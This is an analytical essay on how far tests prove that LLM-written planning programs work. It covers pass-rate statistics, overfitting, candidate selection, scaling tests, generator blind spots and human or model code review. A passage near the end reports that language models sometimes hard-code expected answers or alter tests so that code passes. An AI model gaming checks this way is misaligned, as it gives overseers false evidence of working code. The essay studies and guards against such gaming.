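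The choice of held-out tasks may account for some of this. Stein and colleagues' collections mix small and large tasks, so a program that works only on small ones gets some credit. In most of the GPT-4 domains, every held-out task was larger than nearly all of the training tasks, and such a program would have scored close to zero. The coverage figures also combine programs that passed all six training tasks with programs that didn't, so they don't show how often programs that passed all six failed on held-out tasks.

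### How much a clean pass proves

Some simple statistics help here. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction *p* of the tasks that an instance generator produces. If someone draws *n* of these tasks at random, without regard to the program, it solves all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability is down to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

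A program with a higher failure rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of a clean pass.

| Independent tasks, all solved | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many tests. The 95% refers to the method, not to any particular program. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues explain in *PyDSMC* that, for confidence intervals in general, a method with 95% confidence gives intervals that contain the true value in 95% of the cases where it is used.

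Passing all six tasks is weak evidence that a program works in general, even if the tasks are a random sample, because a program that fails on more than a third of all tasks could still pass all six.

The bound also applies to the held-out results. Each program in the GPT-4 study faced 30 held-out tasks, so the bound on the failure rate of a program that solved them all is 9.5%. The 300 held-out tasks per domain don't lower that bound to 1%, because they were split among different programs. The ten perfect programs in Forest are also only a sample of what GPT-4 might write, so the chance that the next conversation produces a program that fails the same kind of test could still be as high as 26%.

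Stein and colleagues used between 25 and 275 held-out tasks per domain. If these were random draws, a perfect score would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 11% in the smallest collections and 1.1% in the largest. The actual rate can be much lower. When the researchers read a set of programs with perfect scores, they found that each one solves every task its generator can produce, which the tests alone couldn't have shown.

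### Why repaired programs are different

The formula assumes that the program doesn't depend on the tasks, which isn't true of training tasks. In the extreme case, a program could store six plans, one for each training task, and crash on everything else. It would pass all six tests even though its failure rate would be close to 100%.

Repair can also tailor a program to the training tasks, though usually to a lesser degree. Suppose a Ferry program fails on a task in which car3 starts at its destination. A good repair makes the program skip every car that is already in place, while a bad one makes it skip car3. Both versions now pass that task, and the script can't tell them apart unless the bad one fails another training task. The loop continues until every task passes or the repair limit is reached, so a clean pass partly reflects the model's ability to get programs past these particular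 tests, as well as the quality of the program.

A training task is more informative if it never triggered a repair, so the eight such tasks in many of GPT-4's successful runs deserve some weight. But even if they count as fully independent tests, passing all eight only lowers the upper bound on the program's failure rate to 31%.

Even if a program was never repaired, passing the training tests is at best evidence that it works on other small tasks, because the training tasks are small. For example, a program that confuses the tenth car with the first would pass any number of tests with nine cars.

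### Choosing among many candidates

Writing several programs and keeping the best is a sensible way to get a working one, and Silver and colleagues suggested doing this by restarting the conversation. GPT-4's results suggest that a single conversation has a 10% chance of producing a correct Spanner program. At that rate, ten conversations have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

The drawback is that a bad program also gets more chances to pass. Consider a program that fails on half of all tasks. It passes six independent tests with probability

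0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

With 20 independent programs of this kind, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (63/64)²⁰ ≈ 27%.

Someone who sees only the winning program might think its result had a 1.6% chance of happening, when the procedure had a more than 25% chance of producing such a result from bad programs alone.

The chance that a passing program is bad depends on how often the model writes a good one. Suppose that half of its candidates are perfect and the rest fail on half of all tasks. Then only about 1.5% of the programs that pass six tests are bad. If just one candidate in a hundred is perfect, about 61% of those that pass are bad. These percentages are the same whether the model writes one candidate or writes up to 20 and stops at the first pass. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the procedure ends with a passing program, good or bad. A clean pass is therefore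 least convincing in domains that are hard for the model, where people also need the most attempts.

Real candidates aren't independent. A repaired program shares most of its code with the previous version, and programs started separately from the same pseudocode inherit the same mistakes. This makes a lucky pass less likely than 27%, because 20 nearly identical programs have little more chance of one than a single program does. But the model sees the failed task before each repair, which makes a pass much more likely than chance. The 27% therefore illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate it for any of these systems.

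Some newer systems compare far more candidates. Murray and colleagues' GenePlan, which is modelled on evolution, keeps a population of ten programs and has a language model combine and alter them to produce ten new ones. It scores each program by the average length of its plans on the training tasks, with a large penalty for every task the program fails, then drops the worst and repeats the process. Every generation adds ten more programs scored on the same tasks, so the winner's average plan length will tend to be a little better on those tasks than on others.

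There is evidence of a similar problem outside planning programs. In *PyDSMC*, Gros and his co-authors trained neural networks to drive around a racetrack and to cross a grid, and evaluated them separately throughout the training. Choosing the version with the best training score often meant choosing one that scored well below the best performer in the separate evaluations. Selection was only part of the cause. Random exploration during training, among other things, also contributed.

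The remedy is to score the chosen program on held-out tasks. Stein and colleagues' 82% is such a score, since the pipeline selected its programs using only the training tasks. They also report results for the best of the three runs in each domain, but they picked that run by its held-out score. This raises the average for DeepSeek-V3.2 by 7 to 14 points, depending on the setting. Some of that difference is real, because some runs produce better programs. But a user would need one set of held-out tasks to find the best run and another to measure it fairly.

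In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the training tests a smaller role. A program by GPT-5.6-Sol must pass them before the model tries to prove that the program solves every task in a stated set. The tests thus filter out obviously wrong programs with little effort, which seems about the right role for six small tasks.

### Testing at growing sizes

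A coverage figure from held-out tasks also doesn't show how a program's success depends on task size. A score of 80% could come from a program that solves 80% of tasks at every size, or from one that solves every task with up to 60 objects and none larger. Only the first could solve a task with 70 objects.

Researchers often use the fixed test sets from planning competitions, which leave large gaps between task sizes and contain few tasks of any one size. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) show that coverage on the Blocksworld competition tasks jumps between 0% and 100% from one size to the next. When they use many random tasks at every size, coverage shows a clear, gradual decline as the tasks get larger.

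Their method takes one size at a time, where size means the number of objects. It first works out which combinations of objects the generator can produce at that size. In Childsnack, where the job is to make sandwiches for children and serve them, the size for *c* children, *t* trays and *s* sandwiches is

*n* = 3*c* + *t* + *s* + 3, with *s* at least as large as *c*.

The method picks a possible combination at random, generates a task and runs the planning method on it. It repeats this until a 90% confidence interval for coverage extends no more than 5 percentage points to either side of the estimate. It then moves on to the next size, and stops when coverage is below 30% at two sizes in a row.

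The number of runs therefore depends on the results. With the usual approximation, a coverage of 50% requires about 270 runs and a coverage of 90% about 100. Most of the computing time goes to the sizes with the least certain outcomes, where a fixed test set tends to have too few tasks.

Gros and his co-authors applied this to neural networks that choose one action at a time, so their results don't directly concern planning programs, but one is relevant to choosing between candidates. They trained each network on small tasks, saved a version after every round of training, and compared ways of choosing a version. In Ferry, the training tasks had 8 to 15 objects. The version with the best coverage on a fixed set of tasks with 16 to 18 objects stayed above the coverage threshold up to 57 objects. A version from the same training run, chosen using tasks that grew for as long as the network could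 handle them, was still above the threshold at around 150 objects, where they ended the test. Choosing with growing tasks gave better results in all nine domains.

People who write planning programs could do something similar. Stein and colleagues used small training tasks partly because they wanted an optimal plan for each one, and optimal plans are hard to find for large tasks. But a validator can check a plan without a known solution, so this difficulty doesn't prevent anyone from using large tasks to choose between finished programs.

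### When every run succeeds

The stopping rule is flawed, especially for good programs, because it estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary. If every run succeeds, the results don't vary, and the interval shrinks to a single point. In principle, the test could then stop after a handful of runs and give a coverage of exactly 100%.

In one PyDSMC experiment, an agent had to drive a car up a hill, and the tool gave an interval from 1.0 to 1.0 for the agent's chance of reaching the top. The tool needed only 1,000 runs to meet its target for that interval. After 1,000 clean runs, the formula for a clean pass would still allow a failure rate of 0.3%, which might be too high for a real vehicle.

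The common methods rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples, so at any particular sample size the interval may contain the true value less often than it should. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) finds this fault in many tools. PyDSMC also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for success rates that avoids the problem but needed about twice as many runs in the experiments. The formula for a clean pass is the one-sided version of this method, so it is the right one for a program that hasn't failed yet.

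In *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues tested Python planning programs from the pseudocode pipeline in Transport, Blocksworld and Satellite, at every even size from 10 to 100 objects. They used a fixed 150 runs per size to avoid stopping too early. The programs did well in Transport and Blocksworld across the whole range, and in Blocksworld they scaled much better than the conventional planner LAMA. The Satellite program did poorly above 50 objects. The tests cut off every plan after 120 actions, so a program would count as failing a large task if its plan needed more than 120 actions, even if that plan would have solved the task.

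If a program solves all 150 tasks at one size, the bound on its failure rate at that size is 2%, compared with 39% from six training tasks. The new bound also applies to each size separately instead of to a mixture. It still covers only the tested sizes and the kinds of task that the generator produces. The tests can also miss rare failures, since a program that fails on one task in a thousand has an 86% chance of solving all 150. If those failures have a common cause, such as an unusual starting state, looking for that cause directly is much quicker than waiting for it to turn up at random.

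## Programs that pass training tests and fail on new tasks

Stein and colleagues do not report what share of programs pass all their training tests and then fail on a held-out task, which would be the most useful number here. As of March 2026, anyone who wanted to calculate this share had to ask them for the tasks. They explain in the notes to their code that they want to release the tasks in a form that is hard to collect as training data for new models.

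Other results suggest such failures are uncommon in the standard domains. Silver and colleagues call them very rare. The main version of GenePlan, the evolutionary system by Murray and colleagues, produced one program for each of eight domains, using 5 to 10 training tasks, and every program solved all of its 30 held-out tasks. In their later work on proofs, Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write 13 programs that each passed six training tasks. Twelve provably solve every task in a stated set, and the thirteenth solved every held-out task the researchers tried. These results slightly overstate how reliable such programs are, because the researchers had checked the strategies beforehand and corrected them where necessary.

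In all of these experiments, though, the new tasks resembled the old ones. They came from the same kind of generator, or from a set that the researchers had defined partly by looking at the generators. A program that solves all of these tasks can still fail on one that looks different.

### Accidents of the training tasks

A program can rely on a regularity in the training tasks that has nothing to do with the rules of the domain. In Miconic, the elevator domain, a task can have several buildings, but the PDDL files don't list them. They only state which floors are above which others, so two floors belong to the same building if one of them is above the other. With these facts in a set called `above`, a Python program can test this directly:

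```python
same_building = (f, g) in above or (g, f) in above
```

But the generator also gives the floors names like f1-b0, for floor 1 of building 0, and a program can get the same answer from the names:

```python
same_building = f.split("-")[1] == g.split("-")[1]
```

Stein and colleagues examined three Miconic programs with perfect scores, and all three depend on how the floors are named. Names have no meaning in PDDL, so a task could legally call its floors "lobby" and "roof", but these programs couldn't tell which building those floors belong to. The held-out tasks didn't reveal this because the generator names floors the same way every time.

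A script can easily test for this kind of accident by giving all the objects random names before each run, which doesn't change the task in any way that matters. If the script did this while the model was still repairing its program, a program that reads the names would fail its training tests, and that failure could lead the model to use the `above` facts instead.

Programs can also pass by accident because the training tasks are small, and larger held-out tasks can reveal this. Planning programs usually keep their own record of the state while they add actions to the plan, and Stein and colleagues found that models often write programs that update this record incorrectly. One Logistics program crashed on a training task because it tried to delete the fact that truck t0 was at location l0-0, which wasn't in its record. If every training task had needed each truck only once, a mistake in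 updating a truck's location could have gone unnoticed until a larger task needed the same truck twice. Stein and colleagues suggest giving the model code for the effects of each action, which a script could derive from the PDDL file.

Their error counts fit this explanation. The counts cover finished programs that failed at least one held-out task, including those that had already failed a training task. For all four models, the most common error was a plan with an action that couldn't be carried out (35% to 51% of errors, depending on the model). Plans that stopped short of the goal made up 24% to 32%, crashes 13% to 23%, and timeouts 12% to 15%.

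### Situations that the generator never produces

Task generators usually create tasks with nothing under way at the start, so a program never has to handle a task that begins partway through. Stein and colleagues read programs with perfect scores in 12 domains and noted what would make them fail. In six of the domains, the programs can fail if the task starts with, for example, a ball already in the robot's gripper, a package in a truck or a car aboard the ferry. In nine, they fail if the goal specifies where a vehicle, robot or person has to end up.

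By the definition of a generalized plan, these programs are correct for the set of tasks that the generator can produce, so one could argue that they haven't failed. That argument would hold if benchmark scores were all that mattered.

It is less convincing to someone who wants to use the program, because real tasks often start midway. If a truck breaks down with packages on board, the company needs a new plan for a task that starts with packages already in a truck.

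### The Satellite case

The best-documented example of such a failure is in Satellite, where satellites have to take pictures of given directions in given modes, such as infrared. A satellite has one or more instruments but only enough power to run one at a time. To take a picture, it switches on an instrument, turns to a calibration target, calibrates the instrument, turns to the required direction and takes the picture.

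A satellite must have the fact power_avail before one of its instruments can be switched on. In every task from the usual generator, all satellites start with this fact. Stein and colleagues describe a program that takes the pictures one by one and switches the instrument off after each, so power is available again for the next. This works as long as all the instruments are off at the start.

Now suppose a satellite carries camera1 and camera2, camera1 is already on, and the goal is a picture only camera2 can take. A plan that begins by switching on camera2 is invalid because camera1 is using the satellite's power. The correct plan needs just one more action, switching off camera1 first.

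Müller and colleagues measured how much this matters. They described the unusual tasks with a logical formula, which requires a satellite *s* and an instrument *i* such that, in the starting state,

on_board(*i*, *s*) ∧ power_on(*i*) ∧ ¬power_avail(*s*).

They then gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, the existing generator and the formula, and asked it to change the generator as little as possible so that every task satisfied the formula. A script tested the new generator on 50 tasks at each size from 10 to 60 objects, checking for crashes, wrong sizes, goals that were already true and clearly unsolvable tasks.

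The script checked the formula with Z3, a theorem prover from Microsoft. It gave Z3 the formula and a list marking every possible fact about the task as true or false, and Z3 determined whether they were consistent. If they weren't, the task violated the formula, and Z3 returned a group of conflicting statements that the model could use to repair the generator. This check always finishes because each task has finitely many objects. The model needed three rounds and six minutes to produce a generator with no detected faults.

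Müller and colleagues applied the same tests to every task in the actual evaluation and discarded any that failed. They can therefore be sure that each task started with an instrument on, even though a language model wrote the generator. They did not check that the tasks were legal in every other respect. A Blocksworld generator could produce floating blocks, for example, although they never saw this happen.

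On the new Satellite tasks, the planning program's coverage was 40% to 80%, depending on size. The tasks weren't hard, since the conventional planner LAMA and a neural network trained for the domain both stayed close to 100%. The model had also made the generator add a suitable satellite for every picture, which made the tasks easier than they needed to be, so the program's coverage could be quite different on other tasks with an instrument already on.

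Müller and colleagues also tested special cases in two other domains. In Transport, each task required delivering a single package over at most two roads, with irrelevant trucks and other packages present. In Blocksworld, all the blocks started on the table and had to be stacked into a single tower. The planning programs solved all of the Transport tasks and found the shortest possible plans in Blocksworld.

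The Satellite flaw is easy to fix once someone knows about it. A few lines of code could switch off every instrument before the program starts, and similar code could unload every truck in Logistics. But someone first has to think of a situation in which the program would fail. Stein and colleagues had already described the Satellite flaw, and the targeted tests showed how often it led to failure.

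### Large Satellite tasks

The Satellite program also did poorly on ordinary tasks with more than 50 objects. Every instrument starts switched off in those tasks, so a switched-on instrument can't explain the poor results. Müller and colleagues don't give a reason, but the 45-second time limit or the cut-off at 120 actions could have contributed.

The time limit is an unlikely explanation, since the program works through the pictures one at a time without searching. The limit on actions is more plausible. If the program calibrates and switches off an instrument for every picture, it can need six actions per picture:

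switch on, turn, calibrate, turn, take the picture, switch off.

At that rate, 21 pictures take 126 actions, which is over the limit. A planner that leaves the instrument on needs five actions for the first picture and only two for each of the other 20. If one instrument can take all of them, the total is 5 + 20 × 2 = 45 actions. This would explain how LAMA could do well on the same tasks under the same limit.

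The program may also not have been one of the best. Stein and colleagues' three Satellite runs with GPT-4o and five starts averaged 72% coverage, and not every run produced a program that solved all the held-out tasks. To find out, someone would have to rerun the program on the large tasks without the limit on actions and check whether its plans are valid.

### Results that depend on the order of the data

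According to Stein and colleagues, when an instrument is already on, whether the Satellite program fails depends on which instrument it uses first, and that depends on the order in which Python goes through a set. This order isn't fixed, and for sets of text strings it can change each time Python starts, so the same program can solve a task in one run and fail on it in another.

This makes a single test less informative, because it covers only one of many possible orders. Stein and colleagues' use of four random orders per task helps a lot if the program fails often. Suppose that it fails on half of all orders for a given task. Four runs then reveal the problem with probability

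1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

If a program fails on only one order in ten, the chance of at least one failure across four orders is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%, so the task would usually count as solved.

Sorting the objects and facts before the program uses them would make its behaviour repeatable. The underlying mistake would remain, but the program would keep solving any task it had solved once, as long as the names stayed the same. Failures would also be much easier to investigate.

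### Programs that are correct but too slow

A program can also be correct in principle and take too long on large tasks. Imagine a Ferry program that looks for the shortest plan by trying every order in which the ferry could deliver the cars. With *n* cars there are *n*! orders. If the program can try a million orders per second, the times are as follows:

| Cars | Orders | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.005 seconds |
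| 11 | 39.9 million | 40 seconds |
| 12 | 479 million | 8 minutes |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |

This program would pass any training test with a few cars but exceed a 45-second limit on every task with 12 or more.

In practice, few timeouts seem to come from correct but slow programs. Silver and colleagues found that nearly all of their timeouts came from mistakes in the logic, such as infinite loops. When Stein and colleagues reran an evaluation with 90 seconds per task instead of 45, coverage rose in only four runs, and only slightly. They concluded that the programs had more fundamental problems. The result rules out programs that were just a little too slow, but it is weaker evidence about programs like the one in the table, which couldn't handle even one more car with twice the time.

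Most of the successful programs are fast. In Stein and colleagues' experiments, the best programs were at least as fast as a conventional planner on 88% to 97% of the tasks that both solved, depending on the language model. Murray and colleagues' programs took only about half a second per task on average, even though their method rewards short plans, which could encourage slow searches.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a box in a corner can never come out, so a simple strategy easily gets stuck. The language model tried to write a search program instead, but it solved none of the tasks, while a conventional planner solved most of them within 30 minutes. The search may have been too slow, or it may have contained a mistake. Someone repairing the program would need to know which, and a coverage of zero doesn't show that.

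### Code written to pass the tests

A language model can also write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The simplest such program only stores a plan for each training task. Language models sometimes do something similar when they write ordinary software and can see the tests. For example, they may hard-code the expected answers for known inputs or change the tests.

The repair process gives the model everything it needs to write a program that works only on the training tasks. Stein and colleagues' prompt contains the training tasks that the program has already solved, with their plans, and the full description of one it failed. But they also ask the model to explain why the code doesn't implement a correct strategy, which should direct it towards a general repair.

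Silver and colleagues found that overfitting was very rare, which suggests that in 2023 GPT-4 didn't often write programs that passed the training tests but failed on new tasks. But newer models are much better programmers, so they are also better able to find shortcuts, and the old result isn't strong evidence about them. When Stein and colleagues moved on to formal proofs, they added several checks against cheating.

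Murray and colleagues examine each program's code before they run it and reject anything that isn't on a list of permitted packages, functions and language features. Depending on the list, this can prevent a program from opening files or calling other software, but not from storing six plans, which requires only ordinary Python.

Held-out tasks are a better defence against stored plans. Random names and fresh training tasks in every round would also make stored plans useless. A program that works in general but has a special case for one awkward training task is harder to catch. It may solve nearly all the held-out tasks and fail only on the few that resemble that training task.

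### The same problem outside planning

A familiar problem with inferring programs from examples is that a program can fit the examples and then fail on new inputs. In *CodeARC* (2025), a language model receives some inputs and outputs of a hidden Python function and must write a function that behaves the same way. It can try more inputs on the hidden function, and it receives a counterexample if its answer is wrong.

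In one case, the hidden function checked whether the items in a list were all different. The model wrote a version that compares the items in pairs, and it passed all the given examples. But the hidden function used a set, and Python can't put certain items, such as lists, into a set. When a list contains such items, the hidden function stops with an error, while the model's version returns an answer. The model's version is arguably the better one. As with the Satellite program, whether this counts as a failure depends on what the program was supposed to handle.

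OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 18 models in *CodeARC*, succeeded on 52.7% of the 1,114 functions. The remaining 47.3% includes every kind of failure, not only programs that passed the examples and then failed.

Related evidence comes from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a person or a program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) tests whether making small changes to programs for the correct rules can reproduce people's wrong answers. After leaving out trivial mistakes, the researchers could reproduce 3,636 of 7,402 wrong answers (49%) this way. This suggests that people often infer a rule close to the correct one.

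The 49% is a share of human errors, not the rate at which programs fit an ARC puzzle's examples and fail its test. For each wrong grid it could reproduce, the study also typically found two different programs that produced it. An output therefore doesn't identify the program that produced it. Similarly, a set of valid plans doesn't show which of several possible programs a model has written.

Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a program can pass a small set of tests by luck or by ignoring unusual inputs. In 2023, the EvalPlus project added many more tests to HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and found that some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

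Counterexamples are easier to confirm in planning than in these other fields. Confirming one in *CodeARC* requires the hidden function, and extra tests for a coding exercise require correct answers. Checking a planning program requires only a solvable task and a validator, so anyone with a task generator can look for counterexamples without knowing a correct program. The difficult part is deciding which unusual tasks to generate, and reading the program is a good way to find ideas.

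## What reading the program reveals

People can read a planning program to follow what it does on a single task, to see why it works on every task, or to find conditions it depends on, such as the ferry starting empty. In the two-car Ferry task, for example, stepping through the loop gives seven actions. Following a single task this way takes patience but little skill, and a validator checks the resulting plan faster. Reading could add something to testing when it is done for one of the other two purposes.

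### Reading the Ferry program

To see why the eight lines work for any number of cars, a reader needs a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. This one will do:

- The ferry is empty, and the variable `ferry` holds its actual location.
- Every car that the loop has already handled is at its destination.
- Every other car is where the table `at` puts it.

The statement is true at the start if the ferry starts empty. If it is true before a pass, it is also true afterwards. When the next car is already in place, nothing changes. Otherwise the ferry sails to the car if necessary, takes it aboard, sails to its destination and unloads it. Each action's preconditions are met when its turn comes, and the statement is true again with one more car in place. So after the last pass, every car in the goal is where it should be. This proof by induction works for any number of cars.

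Working through the argument also shows what each line is for. The program needs the test in the fourth line, even though it looks like just a way to save steps. Without it, a car already at its destination B would lead to the action sail(B, B), and Ferry doesn't allow sailing from a place to itself.

Assumptions are harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing from the code. The reader can search systematically by taking each kind of fact in the domain and asking what the program does if such a fact is true at the start, or if it is part of the goal.

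| Kind of fact | True at the start | Part of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| at-ferry(x) | Handled | Ignored, so the plan works only if the ferry happens to end at x |
| at(c, x) | Handled | Handled |
| on(c) | Fails if any car has to move | Ignored, so the plan fails unless the whole goal already holds |
| empty-ferry | Taken for granted | True at the end if it was true at the start |

A car that starts aboard the ferry doesn't always make the program stop with an error. If the car has no destination, the loop never reaches it, and the program returns a normal-looking plan. The first boarding in that plan is impossible because the ferry is already full, but a user without a validator might not notice.

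PDDL would also permit a starting state in which one car is in two places. The program can't represent this, but nobody needs it to. The reader therefore has to decide which tasks matter. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) explains that PDDL has no way to specify the intended set of tasks, so the restrictions are usually hidden in the code that generates the tasks. Someone who wants to know whether a program solves all the intended tasks often has to read that code too.

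### A ball that the robot is already holding

Stein and colleagues print a program that DeepSeek wrote for Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The program solved every held-out task. Shortened and with new variable names, its main part looks like this:

```python
for fact in init:
    if fact[0] == "at-robby": robot = fact[1]
    elif fact[0] == "at": where[fact[1]] = fact[2]
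    elif fact[0] == "free": free.append(fact[1])

for ball, target in goals:
    room = where[ball]
    if room != target: deliver(ball, room, target)
```

The first loop goes through the starting state and records the robot's room, each ball's room and the free grippers. The second loop handles the balls named in the goal one at a time. `deliver` stands for the lines that send the robot to the ball, pick the ball up with a free gripper, take it to the target room and drop it.

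The domain also has a fact for a ball in a gripper, carry(b, g), and the first loop has no line for it. A ball the robot is holding isn't in any room, so it has no entry in `where`. If that ball is in the goal, the line `room = where[ball]` stops the program with an error. In the full version, this is line 30, `current_room = ball_locations[ball]`.

A held ball with no destination doesn't cause a failure by itself, because the program never looks up that ball and just uses the other gripper. But if both grippers hold such balls, the program can't move a third ball, although a valid plan would only have to drop one of them first.

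The code also shows that the robot carries one ball at a time, despite having two grippers. If the robot and two balls are in room A and both balls belong in room B, the program's plan has seven actions, though five would be enough. The plan is still valid, so a coverage score wouldn't reflect the extra actions.

An easy fix would be for the program to drop every held ball in the robot's current room before the second loop and record where it is. DeepSeek's Blocksworld program, which Stein and colleagues also print, does the equivalent. It checks at the start whether the hand is holding a block and, if so, puts the block on the table. Because the same model included code for this situation in one domain but not in another, each program has to be read separately.

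### Reading every program with a perfect score

Stein and colleagues read every program with a perfect score that GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote in the five-start version of their pipeline. GPT-4o wrote at least one such program in 12 domains, and DeepSeek did in 14. Stein and colleagues compared each program with the instance generator and concluded that the program solves every solvable task the generator can produce, whatever the size.

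Besides the limits already described (a car that starts aboard the ferry, a goal for the vehicle itself, floor names in a different format), they found some that are specific to one domain, as in these examples from GPT-4o's programs:

| Domain | What the program does | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Takes a newspaper from the base to each reader | In two of three programs, that the deliverer starts at the base |
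| Hiking | Follows a marked trail to the target | That the trail is unbroken, even if there is another route |
| Spanner | Walks straight to the gate, collecting every spanner on the way | That all the nuts are at the gate |
| Heavy | Packs the items in order of weight | That every item should go in the box |

All three Delivery programs had perfect scores, so the tests gave no reason to prefer one of them. Reading the programs showed that only one works from any starting place.

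This kind of reading can establish a conclusion about infinitely many tasks, which tests can't do. An expert works out an informal proof that the program must succeed. But no computer checks the steps, and the expert can misunderstand the Python code, the domain or the generator. In a later paper, Stein and colleagues themselves point out that such analyses require manual work by experts.

The Heavy programs show how easily even an expert reader can leave out an assumption. They count how many other items each item is heavier than, and sort by that number. This gives the right order if the task lists every pair, as the generator's tasks always do. But if a user lists only that *a* is heavier than *b* and *b* is heavier than *c*, then *a* and *b* both have a count of one. The program may pack *b* first, and then *a* can't go on top of it, although a valid plan exists with *a* at the bottom.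 Stein and colleagues don't include this case among the limits of the Heavy programs. Their main conclusion still holds, since it concerns only the generator's tasks.

The exercise also doesn't show how often such a reading would catch a faulty program, because Stein and colleagues read only programs that had solved every held-out task. They judged them all correct for the tasks the generator produces, and they may well have been right. Their later machine-checked proofs cover most of the same domains, but for new programs in a different language.

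### Short programs and harder ones

These programs were easy to read. The Gripper program has fewer than 60 lines and the Blocksworld program has 83, and most of the programs consist mainly of a loop over the goal facts. The domains are also standard, so an expert already knows what a correct strategy looks like. In three of the 17 domains, DeepSeek wrote no program with a perfect score, so this analysis had no program to confirm. A program for a hard domain would probably be longer, and the reader would have less idea of what to expect.

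Pereira and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics, functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal, in Python. They concede that unrestricted Python is harder to interpret and verify than more structured forms, such as a weighted sum of fixed features. A reader knows in advance what a weighted sum can depend on, but a Python function's estimate can depend on almost anything, including the order in which the program goes through a set.

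Their example from Blocksworld shows how subtle a mistake can be. Block b1 is on b2, b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. Gemini's first heuristic counted 2 for every misplaced block, subtracted 1 if the hand was holding a block, and added 2 for certain situations in which blocks are in each other's way. At the start, this gives 2 × 2 = 4. The only possible actions are to lift b1 or b3, and after either one the estimate is

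2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5.

The estimate rises whatever the hand does, so a planner that moves only to states with lower estimates gets stuck immediately. Pereira and colleagues traced this to an inconsistency in the heuristic's code, which used one rule for blocked situations when the hand was empty and another when it was holding a block. The final version accounts from the start for the two blocks being in each other's way, so the estimate begins at 6 and falls to 5.

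Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and a reader could easily have approved both. Pereira and colleagues already knew that the heuristic had a problem because their system automatically checked for states in which the planner would get stuck. Reading a program to explain a known failure is much easier than reading it to find an unknown one.

### Whether programs are as readable as people assume

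Researchers have measured readability mostly for programmatic policies. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action in each state, and a programmatic policy is one written as a program instead of a neural network. People often recommend programmatic policies because they expect them to be interpretable. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) say they know of no systematic evaluation of whether they are, probably because it would require people who can program, which is expensive.

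The LINT score is a proposed cheaper measure. One language model describes a program in words, a second tries to rebuild the program from that description, and the score is how closely the rebuilt program matches the original. Deliberately obfuscated programs got lower scores, as they should. But the score measures whether code can be put into words, and a faulty program can be as easy to describe as a correct one. For example, one model could describe the Gripper program accurately, and another could rebuild it with the same gap.

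The studies with people are also limited. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four types of policy for the video game Pong seemed most interpretable, and told them they didn't have to read the policies carefully. Their answers therefore reflect how readable the policies look, which may be quite different from how well someone would understand them after studying them.

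*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses a more precise notion, simulatability, which concerns how people work out a policy's action from a state. The researchers measured it without human participants and reached conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. No type of policy offered the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task. Simulatability is closest to following a planning program's code on one task, which is the least demanding way to read the program.

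One of the programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) chooses between scheduling rules by calculating a weighted sum of five measurements of the current workload. A reader can easily calculate which rule it will choose, but it is much harder to tell whether a weight of 0.84 is right or whether the chosen rule will work well in every factory. The paper gives plausible explanations for some of the weights but leaves studies with human readers to future work.

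### How well people review AI-written code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. The files averaged 77 lines, about the length of the planning programs above. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model, so any difference in how participants read those passages came from the label.

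Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was more complex. Their eye movements suggest that they didn't read it any more thoroughly. The researchers had put faults into the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped. Fourteen participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, and some of them treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. For a planning program, the equivalent of the prompt would be the PDDL domain and a clear statement of which tasks the program has to solve.

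In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-written code containing small bugs that the researchers had injected, and 89.57% of the sessions ended in success. This is encouraging, but the students could test and repair the code as well as read it. Neither study measured how often people find a fault by reading alone. Without that number, it is hard to say how far to trust an ordinary programmer's approval of a planning program.

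### Whether a second model can do the reading

Language models are inexpensive reviewers, and they now do very well on short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java programs, each with a written statement of what the program should do. When the models had to give an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, they accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the actual bug.

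At these rates, if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the reviewer would reject nearly all of the 10 and about five of the 90 correct ones. About a third of its rejections would be false alarms.

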